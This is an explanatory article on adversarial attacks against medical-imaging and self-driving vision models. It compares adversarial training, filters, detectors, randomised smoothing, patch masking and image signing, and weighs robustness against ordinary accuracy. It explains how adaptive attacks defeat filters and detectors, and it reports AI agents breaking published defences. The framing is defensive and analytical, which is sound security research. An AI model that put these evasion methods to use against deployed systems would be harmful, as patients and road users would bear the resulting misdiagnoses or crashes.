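|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 61.7% | 46.4% | 32.0% |
| Tied to the original model | 71.9% | 46.1% | 22.8% |

The tied model kept ten more points of clean accuracy than the other and was equally robust under the weaker attack, but it was clearly less robust under the stronger one.

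The researchers had decided in advance to accept a loss of at most five points on a separate set of city images. The tied model lost 4.6 points there, but 17.0 on Nordland and 21.1 on another collection with large changes in lighting and season. A developer who confirms that the loss is within the limit in one city may therefore find that it exceeds the limit elsewhere.

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) instead varied the strength of the training attacks from image to image. Some images were so close to the boundary between two classes that an attack with a tenth of the usual budget could change the model's answer. Weakening the training attacks on these images hardly affected robustness, and a suitable reduction improved clean accuracy. Weakening them on the remaining images made the model much less robust.

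The new method therefore uses weaker attacks for images near the boundary. It also makes two varied copies of each image, attacks both and blends the attacked copies. The model's prediction for the blend should match an equivalent blend of its predictions for the two unattacked copies. This encourages its predictions to change gradually as the image changes.

On CIFAR-10, the method raised the clean accuracy of ResNet-18, a small network, from 82.92% with ordinary adversarial training to 83.69%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 47.94%. Bunzel lists a standard ResNet-18 at 93.02%, so the loss in clean accuracy shrank only from about 10.1 to 9.3 points. A larger network helped more, reaching 87.54% clean accuracy and 51.76% under attack with the same method.

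With small networks, Wang and colleagues best balanced clean accuracy and robustness by combining the method with an existing one that averages the model's parameters during training. The combination reached 82.76% clean accuracy and 51.65% accuracy under AutoAttack, both less than one percentage point higher than its closest competitor.

Another option is to combine a standard model's answers with those of a robust one. Bunzel compared 98 robust models on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, and a mixture called MixedNUTS came closest to the best standard model, with a loss of 4.27 points in clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy must be below 75.28%, the highest among the 98 models.

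Mixing a robust model with a standard one can help. Suppose, in a simplified case with two possible labels, the mixture gives the robust model three-quarters of the weight and the standard model one quarter.

| Image | Robust model's probability for the correct label | Standard model's probability for the correct label | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 70% | 1% | 53%, correct |
| Ordinary, robust model unsure | 45% | 99% | 59%, correct |
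| Ordinary, robust model confidently wrong | 20% | 99% | 40%, wrong |

The mixture works well if the robust model's confidence is fairly high when it is right and low when it is wrong. It also runs two networks for every image, which matters more in a car than in a clinic.

Traffic sign classifiers may lose little or no accuracy when they are made robust. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a classifier that learns to link each picture of a sign with a written description, without seeing any attacked images. The researchers tested four network designs on one German and one American collection of signs. Robustness improved against every attack they tried, and clean accuracy rose in seven of the eight combinations. This fits Raghunathan and colleagues' argument that a model can be both accurate and robust on tasks where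 people are both.

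## Detectors, filters and guarantees

Hospitals and carmakers can also defend a model without training it to resist attacks. They can filter each image before the model processes it, reject images that look altered, or run the model on many changed copies of an image and combine the answers. The last method can also provide a mathematical guarantee of robustness. These defences mostly avoid the accuracy loss of adversarial training, but they cause other problems on ordinary inputs, such as false alarms and lost detail.

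### Filtering the image

A pixel attack depends on many small, precise changes, so a slight blur might destroy it while leaving the anatomy visible. Dietrich and McShannon (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound*, tried three filters on a network that outlines lumps in the thyroid gland. They scored each outline with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area it shares with a radiologist's outline divided by the sum of the two areas, so a perfect match scores 1.

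The researchers attacked one ultrasound frame for each of 31 nodules. One attack strengthened the natural speckle near the nodule's edge, and the other altered the fine texture of the whole image by changing some of its spatial frequencies. Both were black-box attacks that used 500 queries per image, but the attacker knew the correct outline, which a real attacker rarely would.

| Filter | No attack | Speckle attack | Frequency attack |
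|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Average over five randomly resized and blurred copies | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Fixed blur and noise removal | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Five randomly altered copies, weighted by agreement | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

The fixed filter recovered 36% of the quality lost to the speckle attack, and the other two recovered 29% and 28%. The gains against the frequency attack were small, and none was statistically significant. With only 31 images, the test had less than a 5% chance of detecting gains that small, so Dietrich and McShannon call this result inconclusive.

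On unattacked images, no filter lowered the Dice score by more than about 0.003. But with the fixed filter, the network found 81% of the nodule tissue, up from 76%, while the share of the outlined area that was nodule fell from 81% to 76%. The outlines therefore tended to get bigger. If a clinic installed the filter between two of a patient's scans, a stable nodule might seem to have grown.

Dietrich and McShannon computed their attacks against the unfiltered network, so the results don't show how well the filter works against an attacker who knows about it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) studied attackers who know about the defence, using nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on hiding the gradient that attacks such as PGD follow. Some put a filter with no usable gradient in front of the model, and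 others altered the image at random.

Attackers can get around both tricks. A filter has to leave an ordinary image almost unchanged, so the attacker can approximate the gradient well by ignoring the filter. The attacker can handle random changes by averaging the gradient over many draws. Athalye and colleagues completely defeated six of the seven defences and partly defeated the seventh. Under attack, a defence that removed noise from ImageNet pictures had 0% accuracy, while the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 47%.

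### Detecting the attack

A detector flags suspicious images, without repairing them, so that a person can look at them or the system can withhold its answer. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) presents a detector for radiology that needs no extra model. It adds weak random noise to a scan and compares the diagnostic model's output before and after. Noise barely changes the output for an ordinary scan, but it can disrupt an attack and push the output back toward the correct diagnosis. The detector repeats this eight times and flags the scan if the typical shift exceeds a threshold.

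The researchers tested the detector on chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs, using three network designs and four attacks. On average, it caught 94.8% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean ones. Those figures exclude attacks that failed to change the diagnosis. When a test on 624 chest X-rays included them, the detector caught 86.1% of attacked images, although missing a failed attack does little harm.

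Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska conclude that nobody can craft an adaptive attack against their method, because an attack that survives noise is hard to make, but they didn't try to make one. Their attacks also stopped as soon as the model's answer flipped, which left each image just past the boundary between the two diagnoses, where a little noise easily changes the answer back. An attacker who continued until the model was confident in the wrong answer would probably be harder to catch. Attacks that survive noise do exist. Han and colleagues added random noise to an altered heart tracing 1,000 times, and the network misread every version.

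Earlier detectors looked just as strong before anyone attacked them directly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten and defeated them all. On handwritten digits, two of the detectors, both trained on attacked images, caught about 98% of attacks when the attacker ignored the detector. Carlini and Wagner then treated the classifier and the detector as a single network and searched for changes that fooled both. The search succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger on average. On CIFAR-10 pictures, the same two detectors had to reject 40% of clean pictures to catch 70% of attacks, even when the attacker didn't know about them.

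*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. In 2020, one group defeated thirteen defences that their developers had already tested with their own adaptive attacks. Given that record, a claim that no adaptive attack is possible needs either a proof or a serious attempt at such an attack that failed, and the radiology detector has neither.

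Adaptive attacks may also require less expertise than they used to. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues gave AI agents the papers and code for published defences and asked them to break each one. In the later conference version, the agents together broke 37% of the defences in real research code. They used models from 2025 or earlier, so current agents would probably do better.

### A thousand false alarms for ten attacks

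Even a detector that nobody has learned to evade may be impractical if attacks are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacked scans and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, and a hospital group uses it on 100,000 scans, 10 of which an attacker has altered:

true alarms = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alarms = 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. If a radiologist needs five minutes to check each flagged scan, checking them all takes about 84 hours, and the radiologist may soon stop expecting to find anything. Ten attacks in 100,000 scans is also a guess, and probably a high one, since nobody has documented an attack of this kind on a hospital. If only one scan were attacked instead of ten, there would still be about 1,000 false alarms.

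Developers choose a detector's false-alarm rate when they set its threshold. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes a common method that needs only clean images. The developer calculates a suspicion score for each image and sets the threshold so that, for example, 2% of the scores exceed it. The false-alarm rate stays at 2% only if later images resemble those used for calibration, so a new scanner could raise it.

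The table shows how much the rate matters if sensitivity stays at 95%.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms in 100,000 scans | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| 3% | 3,000 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.027% | 27 | 26% |

The lowest false-alarm rate comes from *VoteAlign* (2026), a detector that caught at least 99.48% of attacked inputs in each of five tests, one of them with AutoAttack. A hospital could manage 27 false alarms. But the comparison used the same attacks on eight detectors, so it doesn't show how well VoteAlign would detect an attack designed for it. *Learning to Verify* (2026) does report attacks aimed at the detector's own score, with a threshold that rejects 5% of clean images. If an attack designed for the detector succeeds, the hospital catches almost none of the ten altered scans and still has to check all the false alarms.

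False alarms are even less tolerable in a car. At 30 frames per second, a 1% false-alarm rate means about 18 false alarms a minute. The AD² detector raised none on 4,450 samples, but a camera produces that many frames in about two and a half minutes.

### Turning a vote into a guarantee

A certified defence avoids the contest between detectors and adaptive attacks by proving that no attack within a stated limit can change the answer. Randomised smoothing, the best-known method for small pixel changes, does this with a vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large the limit is. The procedure has four steps:

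1. Make many copies of the image and add different random noise to each. The standard deviation of the noise is σ (sigma).
2. Classify every copy and take the most common label as the answer.
3. From the votes, calculate a cautious lower estimate p of the winning label's true share, to allow for luck in the noise.
4. If p is above 50%, calculate the guaranteed radius R:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, converts a share into a number of standard deviations. It gives 0 for 50%, 1 for about 84% and 2 for about 97.7%. If σ is 0.25 and at least 97.7% of noisy copies get the label "malignant", the radius is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

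The guarantee works because the noisy copies of an altered image largely overlap with those of the original, so a small change can't move many votes. Cohen and colleagues calculated that, in the worst case, a change of size 0.25 would cut the share for "malignant" in this example from 97.7% to 84%, and a change of 0.5 would cut it to 50%. For any change smaller than 0.5, "malignant" keeps its majority, whatever the attacker knows. The only uncertainty is the small chance that the sample of noisy copies was misleading.

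The radius limits the overall change (the root of the summed squares), not the change to each pixel. With a radius of 0.5, the guarantee covers a change of 127 brightness steps out of 255 to one pixel, or 4 steps to each of 1,000 pixels. It doesn't cover a single-step change to every pixel in a grey scan of 224 × 224 pixels, which adds up to 0.88. Ma and colleagues needed only that much change per pixel to cut their chest X-ray model's accuracy to zero. A conspicuous patch or the printed word "benign" is also far outside the guarantee. Larger images can tolerate more noise, which allows a larger radius.

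More noise also hides detail, which lowers accuracy on clean images. On ImageNet, the smoothed model with the best guarantee at a radius of 0.5 had 67% clean accuracy, compared with 78% for an ordinary network that Athalye and colleagues used. The best model at a radius of 3 had 44% clean accuracy and could guarantee a correct answer for only 12% of images.

Smoothing can be applied to any classifier, but it works well only if the classifier is accurate on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that, on CIFAR-10, one smoothing method certified 12.8% of images with ordinary training and 60.4% with training on noisy images. So in practice, developers usually have to retrain the classifier.

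The vote is also slow. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet pictures with up to 100,000 noisy copies each took more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or nearly two minutes per picture. That delay might be acceptable in a radiology department but not in a moving car. The Laplace-bridged method replaces much of the sampling with a calculation and is nearly ten times as fast.

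Certification has barely reached medicine. According to *CalCErt* (2026), recent work on certified models that outline organs or lesions is a beginning. The paper's method certifies a medical classifier's calibration, which is how closely the classifier's confidence matches its accuracy.

### Masking out a patch

A defence against stickers can use masks instead of noise. PatchCleanser, the standard method, assumes that the attacker can put anything in one patch of limited size. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied PatchCleanser to German traffic signs and a square patch covering 2.4% of the image. It used 36 overlapping square masks, placed so that at least one completely covers the patch wherever it is.

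The defence classifies the image under each of 36 masks. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer. If they disagree, it takes each mask that gave a minority answer and adds every other mask to it, one at a time. If a minority answer stays the same under all of these second masks, the defence returns it. Otherwise, it returns the majority answer.

To certify an unattacked image, the software checks that the model gives the correct label under every single mask and every pair, 666 combinations in all. If an attacker later adds a patch, the mask that covers it still produces the correct label with any second mask. A mask that leaves the patch visible may produce a wrong label, but adding the covering mask restores the correct one. The second round therefore rejects any wrong minority answer and always accepts the correct answer.

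This defence certified only 4.8% of the signs with an ordinarily trained ResNet-50. A mask over the centre can hide the digits of a speed limit, so that a 30 looks like an 80. Saxena and colleagues retrained the network on masked signs, mostly with the centre covered, and certified accuracy rose to 60.0%. Clean accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 99.2% for the ordinary network without the defence, or 63 mistakes per 1,000 unattacked signs instead of 8. Most of the increase in mistakes came from the masking, not the retraining.

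| Defence | Images | Guarantee covers | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing (Cohen and colleagues) | ImageNet | Overall change of 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Smoothing (Cohen and colleagues) | ImageNet | Overall change of 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| PatchCleanser | ImageNet | One patch, 2% of the image | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCleanser with retraining (Saxena and colleagues) | Traffic signs | One patch, 2.4% of the image | 93.7% | 60.0% |

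The PatchCleanser figures for ImageNet come from *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025). Certified accuracy is a lower bound, whereas AutoAttack gives an upper bound. When Saxena and colleagues digitally added attack patches to the sign images, the defended model classified 85.7% correctly, but they had computed those patches against the undefended model, so only the 60.0% is safe to rely on against an adaptive attacker.

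The guarantee doesn't cover two patches, or one that is larger than expected. Eykholt and colleagues put several stickers on their stop sign. *Position* (2025) argues more generally that certified robustness doesn't yet make a model secure.

Masking also takes time, because each image needs between 36 and 666 runs of the model. For one sign filmed at 30 frames per second, that is up to about 20,000 runs per second. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) needs only one round of masks because several masks cover each possible patch position. On everyday photographs, its certified accuracy was up to 13.4 percentage points higher than PatchCleanser's, with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

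### Comparing sensors and moments

A car's software can compare a camera with a lidar, or one frame with the frames before it. The drawback of these checks depends on what the car does when the two disagree. Suppose each sensor misses 1% of obstacles and reports a false one in 1% of scenes, and their errors are independent.

| The car brakes if | Obstacles missed | Scenes with needless braking |
|---|---|---|
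| Either sensor reports an obstacle | 0.01% | About 2% |
| Both sensors report an obstacle | About 2% | 0.01% |

An attacker who fools one sensor can stop the car if it brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, or hide an obstacle if it brakes only when both do. Slowing down whenever the sensors disagree is a reasonable compromise, but fog or a reflective surface can also make them disagree. Comparing the sensors fails if one object fools both, as the altered traffic cone did in simulation. It also can't help much with a stop sign, because lidar measures the sign's shape and position but generally can't read what is printed on it. A stored map of signs could help, except with temporary signs.

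Checks that compare frames over time can reject a sudden 20-metre jump in an object's position, but they miss an attack that is present from the start or that moves the object slowly enough to look natural. They can also mistake a real object for a false one if it appears suddenly, such as a child running out from behind a parked van. Each frame the software waits for confirmation leaves less distance for braking.

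### Signing the scan

Hospitals can use digital signatures to check where an image came from instead of how it looks. The scanner uses a secret key to sign a hash (a short code calculated from the image), and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An unsigned hash isn't enough, because an attacker who can replace both the scan and its hash can calculate a new one. Without the secret key, the attacker can't produce a valid signature for the altered scan.

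Checking a scan's signature catches invisible pixel changes and forged tumours equally well, and an adaptive attack on the diagnostic model doesn't help the attacker. The check doesn't lower the model's clean accuracy, because the model receives the same pixels. False alarms come from harmless processing, such as compression or cropping, which breaks the signature. The software that does the processing therefore has to sign the new version and link it to the original. The linked signatures form a provenance record of the devices and programs that have handled the image.

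Like a hash, a signature can't reveal a patch on the lens. It also misses text added to a vision-language model's request and changes that malicious software makes inside the scanner before signing. If hospitals accept unsigned scans, an attacker can remove the signature. If they refuse them, a patient who brings a disc from an older clinic may need a second CT scan, with another dose of radiation.

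## How to weigh protection against ordinary errors

Digitally signing scans doesn't affect a model's accuracy, but adversarial training usually lowers it. A calculation shows how often attackers would have to alter inputs before a standard model caused as much harm as a robust one.

### The break-even share

Suppose attackers alter a share q of all inputs, and every mistake does equal harm. Expected harm is then proportional to the share of inputs the model gets wrong:

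share wrong = (1 − q) × (1 − clean accuracy) + q × (1 − robust accuracy)

Switching to the robust model adds mistakes on ordinary inputs and prevents some on attacked ones. If C is the loss in clean accuracy and G is the gain in accuracy under attack, the two models tie when (1 − q) × C = q × G, which gives

q = C / (C + G)

The standard model does less harm below this share, and the robust model does less harm above it. If an error caused by an attack does k times as much harm as an ordinary one, the formula becomes q = C / (C + k × G). The table applies this formula to the tissue slides and retinal scans of Mouton and colleagues, whose standard models got almost nothing right under attack.

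| Images | Clean loss (C) | Gain under attack (G) | Break-even share, equal harm | Break-even share, attacked error ten times as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 12.47 points | About 57.45 points | 17.8% | 2.1% |
| Retinal scans | 10.30 points | About 59.00 points | 14.9% | 1.7% |

These shares illustrate the method and are not findings of the study. The images were far smaller than clinical ones, and balanced accuracy weights every class as if it were equally common. The factor of ten is an assumption meant to represent an attacker who picks the most damaging error.

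Even a 2% attack rate is high. If attackers altered 10 slides in 100,000, the robust tissue model would make about 12,500 extra mistakes on ordinary slides while preventing about six on altered ones. A mistake on an altered slide would have to do roughly 2,200 times as much harm as one on an ordinary slide to justify switching to the robust model.

Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021) derived the same formula from game theory in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* and put the break-even share at about 17% for a CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues. If the standard models get nothing right under attack, Bunzel's averages for matched designs imply break-even shares of about 12% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 15% on ImageNet and 35% on CIFAR-100.

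A break-even share is only as reliable as the robust accuracy used to calculate it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, reproduced a graph in which a defence called adversarial logit pairing was worth using if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. In the same month, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, cut that defence's accuracy to 0.6% with a stronger attack. If the robust tissue model's accuracy under attack also fell to 0.6%, its break-even share would rise from 18% to 95%.

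### Attackers who respond

The formula treats q as fixed, but q depends on whether attackers decide an attack is worthwhile. Samsinger and colleagues model this choice. If a failed attempt brings no penalty, an attack is worthwhile when its chance of success exceeds its cost divided by the reward.

Suppose a wrong diagnosis is worth $1,000 to a fraudster. Attacks on the standard tissue model almost always succeed, so an attempt pays if it costs less than $1,000. The robust model still misdiagnoses about 43% of attacked slides, so an attempt pays if it costs less than about $425. Switching models would deter only fraudsters whose costs fall between those amounts. Samsinger and colleagues expect costs and penalties to be close to zero in practice, in which case the robust model would deter almost nobody.

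A defender might have reason to use the standard model even against a determined attacker. If the attacker can reach only 1% of inputs and the break-even share is 17%, the standard model makes fewer mistakes than the robust one, even when the attacker alters every input within reach. This assumes that all errors do equal harm.

Attackers can also change targets. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give a hypothetical example with two possible attacks, A with a 30% chance of success and B with 60%. If the defender simply predicts that the attacker will choose B, it seems best to defend only against B. But an attacker who can find out in advance whether B would work has a 40% chance of switching to A. In that case, defending only against B saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the defence saves 576,000. Similarly, if a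 hospital protects only its X-ray model, a fraudster may attack its skin model instead.

Brown and Cox recommend considering a range of attack probabilities and choosing the option whose worst expected result is least bad. Suppose the share of attacked tissue slides could be anywhere from 0% to 1%, and an attacked error does 100 times the usual harm. Per 100 slides, the standard model's worst expected result is as harmful as about 111 ordinary errors and the robust model's about 66, so the rule selects the robust model. If an attacked error does only 10 times the usual harm, the worst results are about 21 and 28, and the rule selects the standard model. The rule avoids a false forecast of the attack rate, but its answer depends on the top of the range, which hospitals have no data to set.

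### Shared flaws, unequal errors and poor images

An average also doesn't show whether errors happen together. Ordinary mistakes are usually scattered across patients and roads, but an attacker who finds one pattern that fools a model may be able to reuse it in every hospital or car with the same model. Adversarial training makes such patterns harder to find, but if a hospital chain installs one robust model everywhere, all its hospitals share that model's remaining flaws. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that attacks computed on adversarially trained models transfer better to other models, so a stolen or published robust model could help someone attack other systems.

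The formula gives a missed disease and a false alarm the same weight. Suppose 10 of 1,000 people screened have cancer. If the robust model loses ten points of sensitivity, it misses one more cancer. If it loses ten points of specificity, it raises 99 more false alarms. The lost sensitivity does more harm only if one missed cancer is worse than 99 false alarms. Before calculating a break-even share, a developer therefore needs to know how both sensitivity and specificity change, and which kind of error an attacker would want to cause.

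The formula also leaves out the robust models' advantage on degraded images, which Mouton and colleagues measured at 20.89 points on tissue slides and 33.18 on retinal scans. If those gains replace G, the robust and standard models tie when 37% of tissue slides or 24% of retinal scans are degraded, even without attacks. Those shares are plausible for a clinic with poor equipment, though training a standard model on degraded images might reduce accuracy less.

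A model that copes well with poor images can still be vulnerable to attacks. In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026), several networks lost only a few points under common image corruptions, but none was robust to gradient attacks.

### The case for planning for the worst

Some researchers object to the break-even calculation because they think safety-critical systems should be judged by their worst behaviour. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) argues that worst-case behaviour matters more as machine learning moves into high-stakes uses. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) distinguishes testing worst-case behaviour from defending against a real attacker. An engineer may want to know how badly a self-driving car's vision system can fail even if nobody plans to attack it.

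A test of commercial truck-driving software supports this view. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) simulated another vehicle cutting in front of the truck and added errors to its perceived position. The truck never crashed in 2,000 simulations with random errors, but that is still compatible with a crash rate of up to about 0.15%.

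The researchers then used two programs that learn which errors are dangerous. The first caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs, and the second in nine of 300. The first program relied on far less probable sequences of errors, so its success rate is a poor measure of the danger on a road. The second program's nine crashes are more worrying because they came from more plausible errors, and the truck could physically have avoided five of them.

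This is a good reason to search for the worst case, but a weaker reason to train against it at the expense of ordinary accuracy. Engineers who find a failure in the planner can often fix it without making the detector worse. Adversarial training also protects only against changes within the limit set during training, so the model can still fail when someone covers a road sign.

### The case for realistic attackers

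Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers to identify a believable attacker before giving up accuracy. In their main example, someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or cover it with a bag, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on any detector. A self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway, since wind can blow them down.

Many natural failures also need fixing. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports that in a simulated scene with rain and a partly hidden stop sign, the detector's average confidence at the car's stopping distance was only about 0.05, compared with a required 0.75.

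Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. A defence that lowers accuracy on such inputs makes this attack easier. The standard tissue model gets about 11% of ordinary slides wrong and the robust one about 24%, so an attacker who can choose among unrelated slides would need about nine attempts on average against the standard model and about four against the robust one.

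Attackers also don't have to stay within a perturbation budget. Gilmer and colleagues drew random lines across handwritten digits and tested the altered images on a robust model that nobody had broken within its stated budget. They typically needed only six attempts to cause an error, and people could still read the digits.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagrees with part of this argument. He points out in a separate passage that errors differ in how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and in whether they work on many models, so a predictable flaw can be worse than a larger number of scattered mistakes. He suggests choosing a model based on an estimate of real conditions, since assuming that attackers are never present is usually too optimistic and assuming that they always are is usually too pessimistic.

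The stop-sign argument is also weaker in medicine. Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing case in which an attacker needs a change that nobody can see. A doctor who alters a patient's photograph to get a claim approved comes close to needing one, because the picture must still match the patient if an auditor checks. Even on the road, people soon notice a fallen sign, while a sticker that looks like graffiti may stay up for months.

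### The case for measuring the chance of failure

Probabilistic robustness offers a compromise between ordinary accuracy and the worst case. It is the probability that a model's correct answer stays correct when a random disturbance alters the input:

probabilistic robustness = P(the answer is still correct for x + δ), with δ drawn at random from a stated distribution

The appeal is clearest for everyday problems such as blur and poor lighting. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, argue that worst-case tests may represent real medical use less well than probabilistic ones. Their ResNet-18 classified 90.68% of clean tissue slides correctly, but its probabilistic robustness was 62.84% under one kind of brightness change and 40.20% under motion blur. Clean accuracy doesn't measure these failures, which can happen in a hospital without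 an attacker.

Attackers don't choose disturbances at random. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 229 models in *PRBench* and found that training on random disturbances kept accuracy on clean inputs high but gave almost no protection against strong attacks. Adversarial training improved robustness to both random disturbances and attacks, so the researchers suggest that separate methods for random disturbances may have limited practical use.

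That suggestion overlooks that the measure counts only images the model gets right before the disturbance. Multiplying the measure by clean accuracy gives roughly the share of all disturbed images that the model gets right. The table shows the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with uniform noise of up to 0.03 or 0.12 of the brightness range.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Right with light noise | Right with heavy noise |
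|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| On random noise | 94.2% | 0% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.8% | 46.3% | 83.5% | 79.5% |
| Hybrid of the two aims | 86.4% | 44.0% | 86.1% | 82.4% |

With light noise, the adversarially trained model is almost perfectly stable but still makes more mistakes than the ordinary one, because it makes more even without noise. It does better only when the noise is heavy. A clinic with good scanners and no attackers would do best with a model trained on random noise. The hybrid method does well in both respects, but each round of training took more than five times as long as with PGD.

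Another objection is that nobody knows the true distribution of disturbances. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, respond by searching a family of distributions for the most damaging one. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 16/255, a ResNet-18 kept 95% to 97% of its correct answers under three standard kinds of random noise, 76% under the worst distribution they found and none under AutoAttack.

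They also proved that this cautious measure always lies between the other two. If the family includes every possible distribution, it includes one that always produces the worst change, so the measure becomes worst-case robustness. The method makes the disagreement with worst-case testing explicit but doesn't settle it, because a developer still has to decide which disturbances are plausible.

### Clinics and roads compared

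The right balance depends on what happens after a mistake, and here medicine and driving differ.

| | Diagnosis | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Chances for error | Often one image or scan per patient | Dozens of frames per second, though tracking removes many errors |
| Time to correct | Minutes to weeks, depending on the disease | Seconds or less |
| Human review | Often a doctor, who may defer to the model | A driver who may not be attentive, or nobody in the car |
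| Physical access | Mainly staff, patients and intruders | Anyone near the road |
| Who bears the harm | The patient, and the insurer in a fraud | Passengers and other road users |

The truck simulations suggest that a vehicle has little time to avoid a crash. In the collisions that Warner and colleagues found with more plausible errors, the crash came an average of 2.24 seconds after the first sign of a near miss. In those where the truck reached a point at which even full braking couldn't prevent the crash, that point came an average of only 0.23 seconds before impact. These averages come from at most nine collisions.

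Improving how a self-driving car responds to hazards may prevent more accidents than making its perception more accurate. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) found in simulations that accident risk depended mostly on how often the driving policy, including its safety monitors, failed to respond properly to hazards. Perception mattered less because the paper assumed that it failed only once in 10,000 to 1,000,000 cases. An attacker can make perception likely to fail at a chosen junction, so the result doesn't apply to attacks.

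In both medical diagnosis and autonomous driving, the company that chooses the model decides whether to accept more ordinary errors in return for protection against rare attacks. Patients and pedestrians, rather than the company, are the ones who get hurt, but they have no say in that decision.

### Four uses and their balance

A screening tool that clears patients without a doctor's review applies its ordinary error rate to thousands of people. If a hospital takes and signs the images itself, a standard model is probably the better choice. The case for a robust model is stronger when an insurer pays according to the model's answer, since *Position* predicts that the danger will grow wherever people have an incentive to manipulate a model. The insurer could run a robust model on submitted claims while the hospital uses a standard one for diagnosis.

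When a model serves as a second reader, checking images that a doctor also reads, the balance depends on which errors the doctor catches. A pixel attack leaves the disease visible, so the doctor may catch a larger share of the errors caused by attacks than of ordinary errors, which tend to involve difficult images. Suppose the doctor catches 80% of the errors caused by attacks and 50% of ordinary ones. An error caused by an attack then does 0.4 times as much harm on average as an ordinary one, and the break-even share for tissue slides rises from 18% to 35%. The higher break-even share favours the standard model, unless the doctor tends to defer to the model.

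A robust model's answers might be easier to check, though. Mouton and colleagues mapped which pixels influenced the diagnosis of a kidney scan. The robust model's map concentrated on relevant anatomy and stayed stable under attack, while the standard model's map looked almost like noise.

A driver supervises a driver-assistance feature but needs perhaps 1.5 seconds to react. The driver can correct a misread speed limit but may be too late to stop sudden braking. Because millions of people may use the feature every day, even a small loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs causes many needless alarms, and annoyed drivers may switch it off. A standard detector with checks across sensors and frames therefore seems a better default than a robust detector that is noticeably less accurate.

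The case for protection is strongest for driverless taxis, because nobody in the car is driving, strangers can approach it and the whole fleet may share a flaw. But if adversarial training adds little protection against attacks that people could carry out on a street, it makes the car less accurate with little benefit. The company can instead make the car slow down when its sensors disagree. This delays passengers by a few minutes but doesn't make the car worse at detecting pedestrians.

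## What medical-device regulators and hospitals require

American and European law both require makers of medical devices to manage cybersecurity risks, and the European Union's AI Act mentions evasion attacks by name. But neither section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act nor Article 15 of the AI Act sets a minimum robust accuracy for diagnostic models or limits how much clean accuracy a manufacturer may give up to improve it, so the manufacturer has to choose and defend its own figures.

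### Duties and recommendations in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most diagnostic AI before a company can sell it in the United States. Section 524B applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that an attacker could exploit. The manufacturer must:

- submit a plan for finding and handling vulnerabilities after the device is on sale
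- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure
- provide updates and patches
- supply a software bill of materials, which lists the device's software components

If an application lacks this information, the FDA can put it on hold during technical screening, according to Blue Goat Cyber, a security company. Reviewers usually raise other gaps later.

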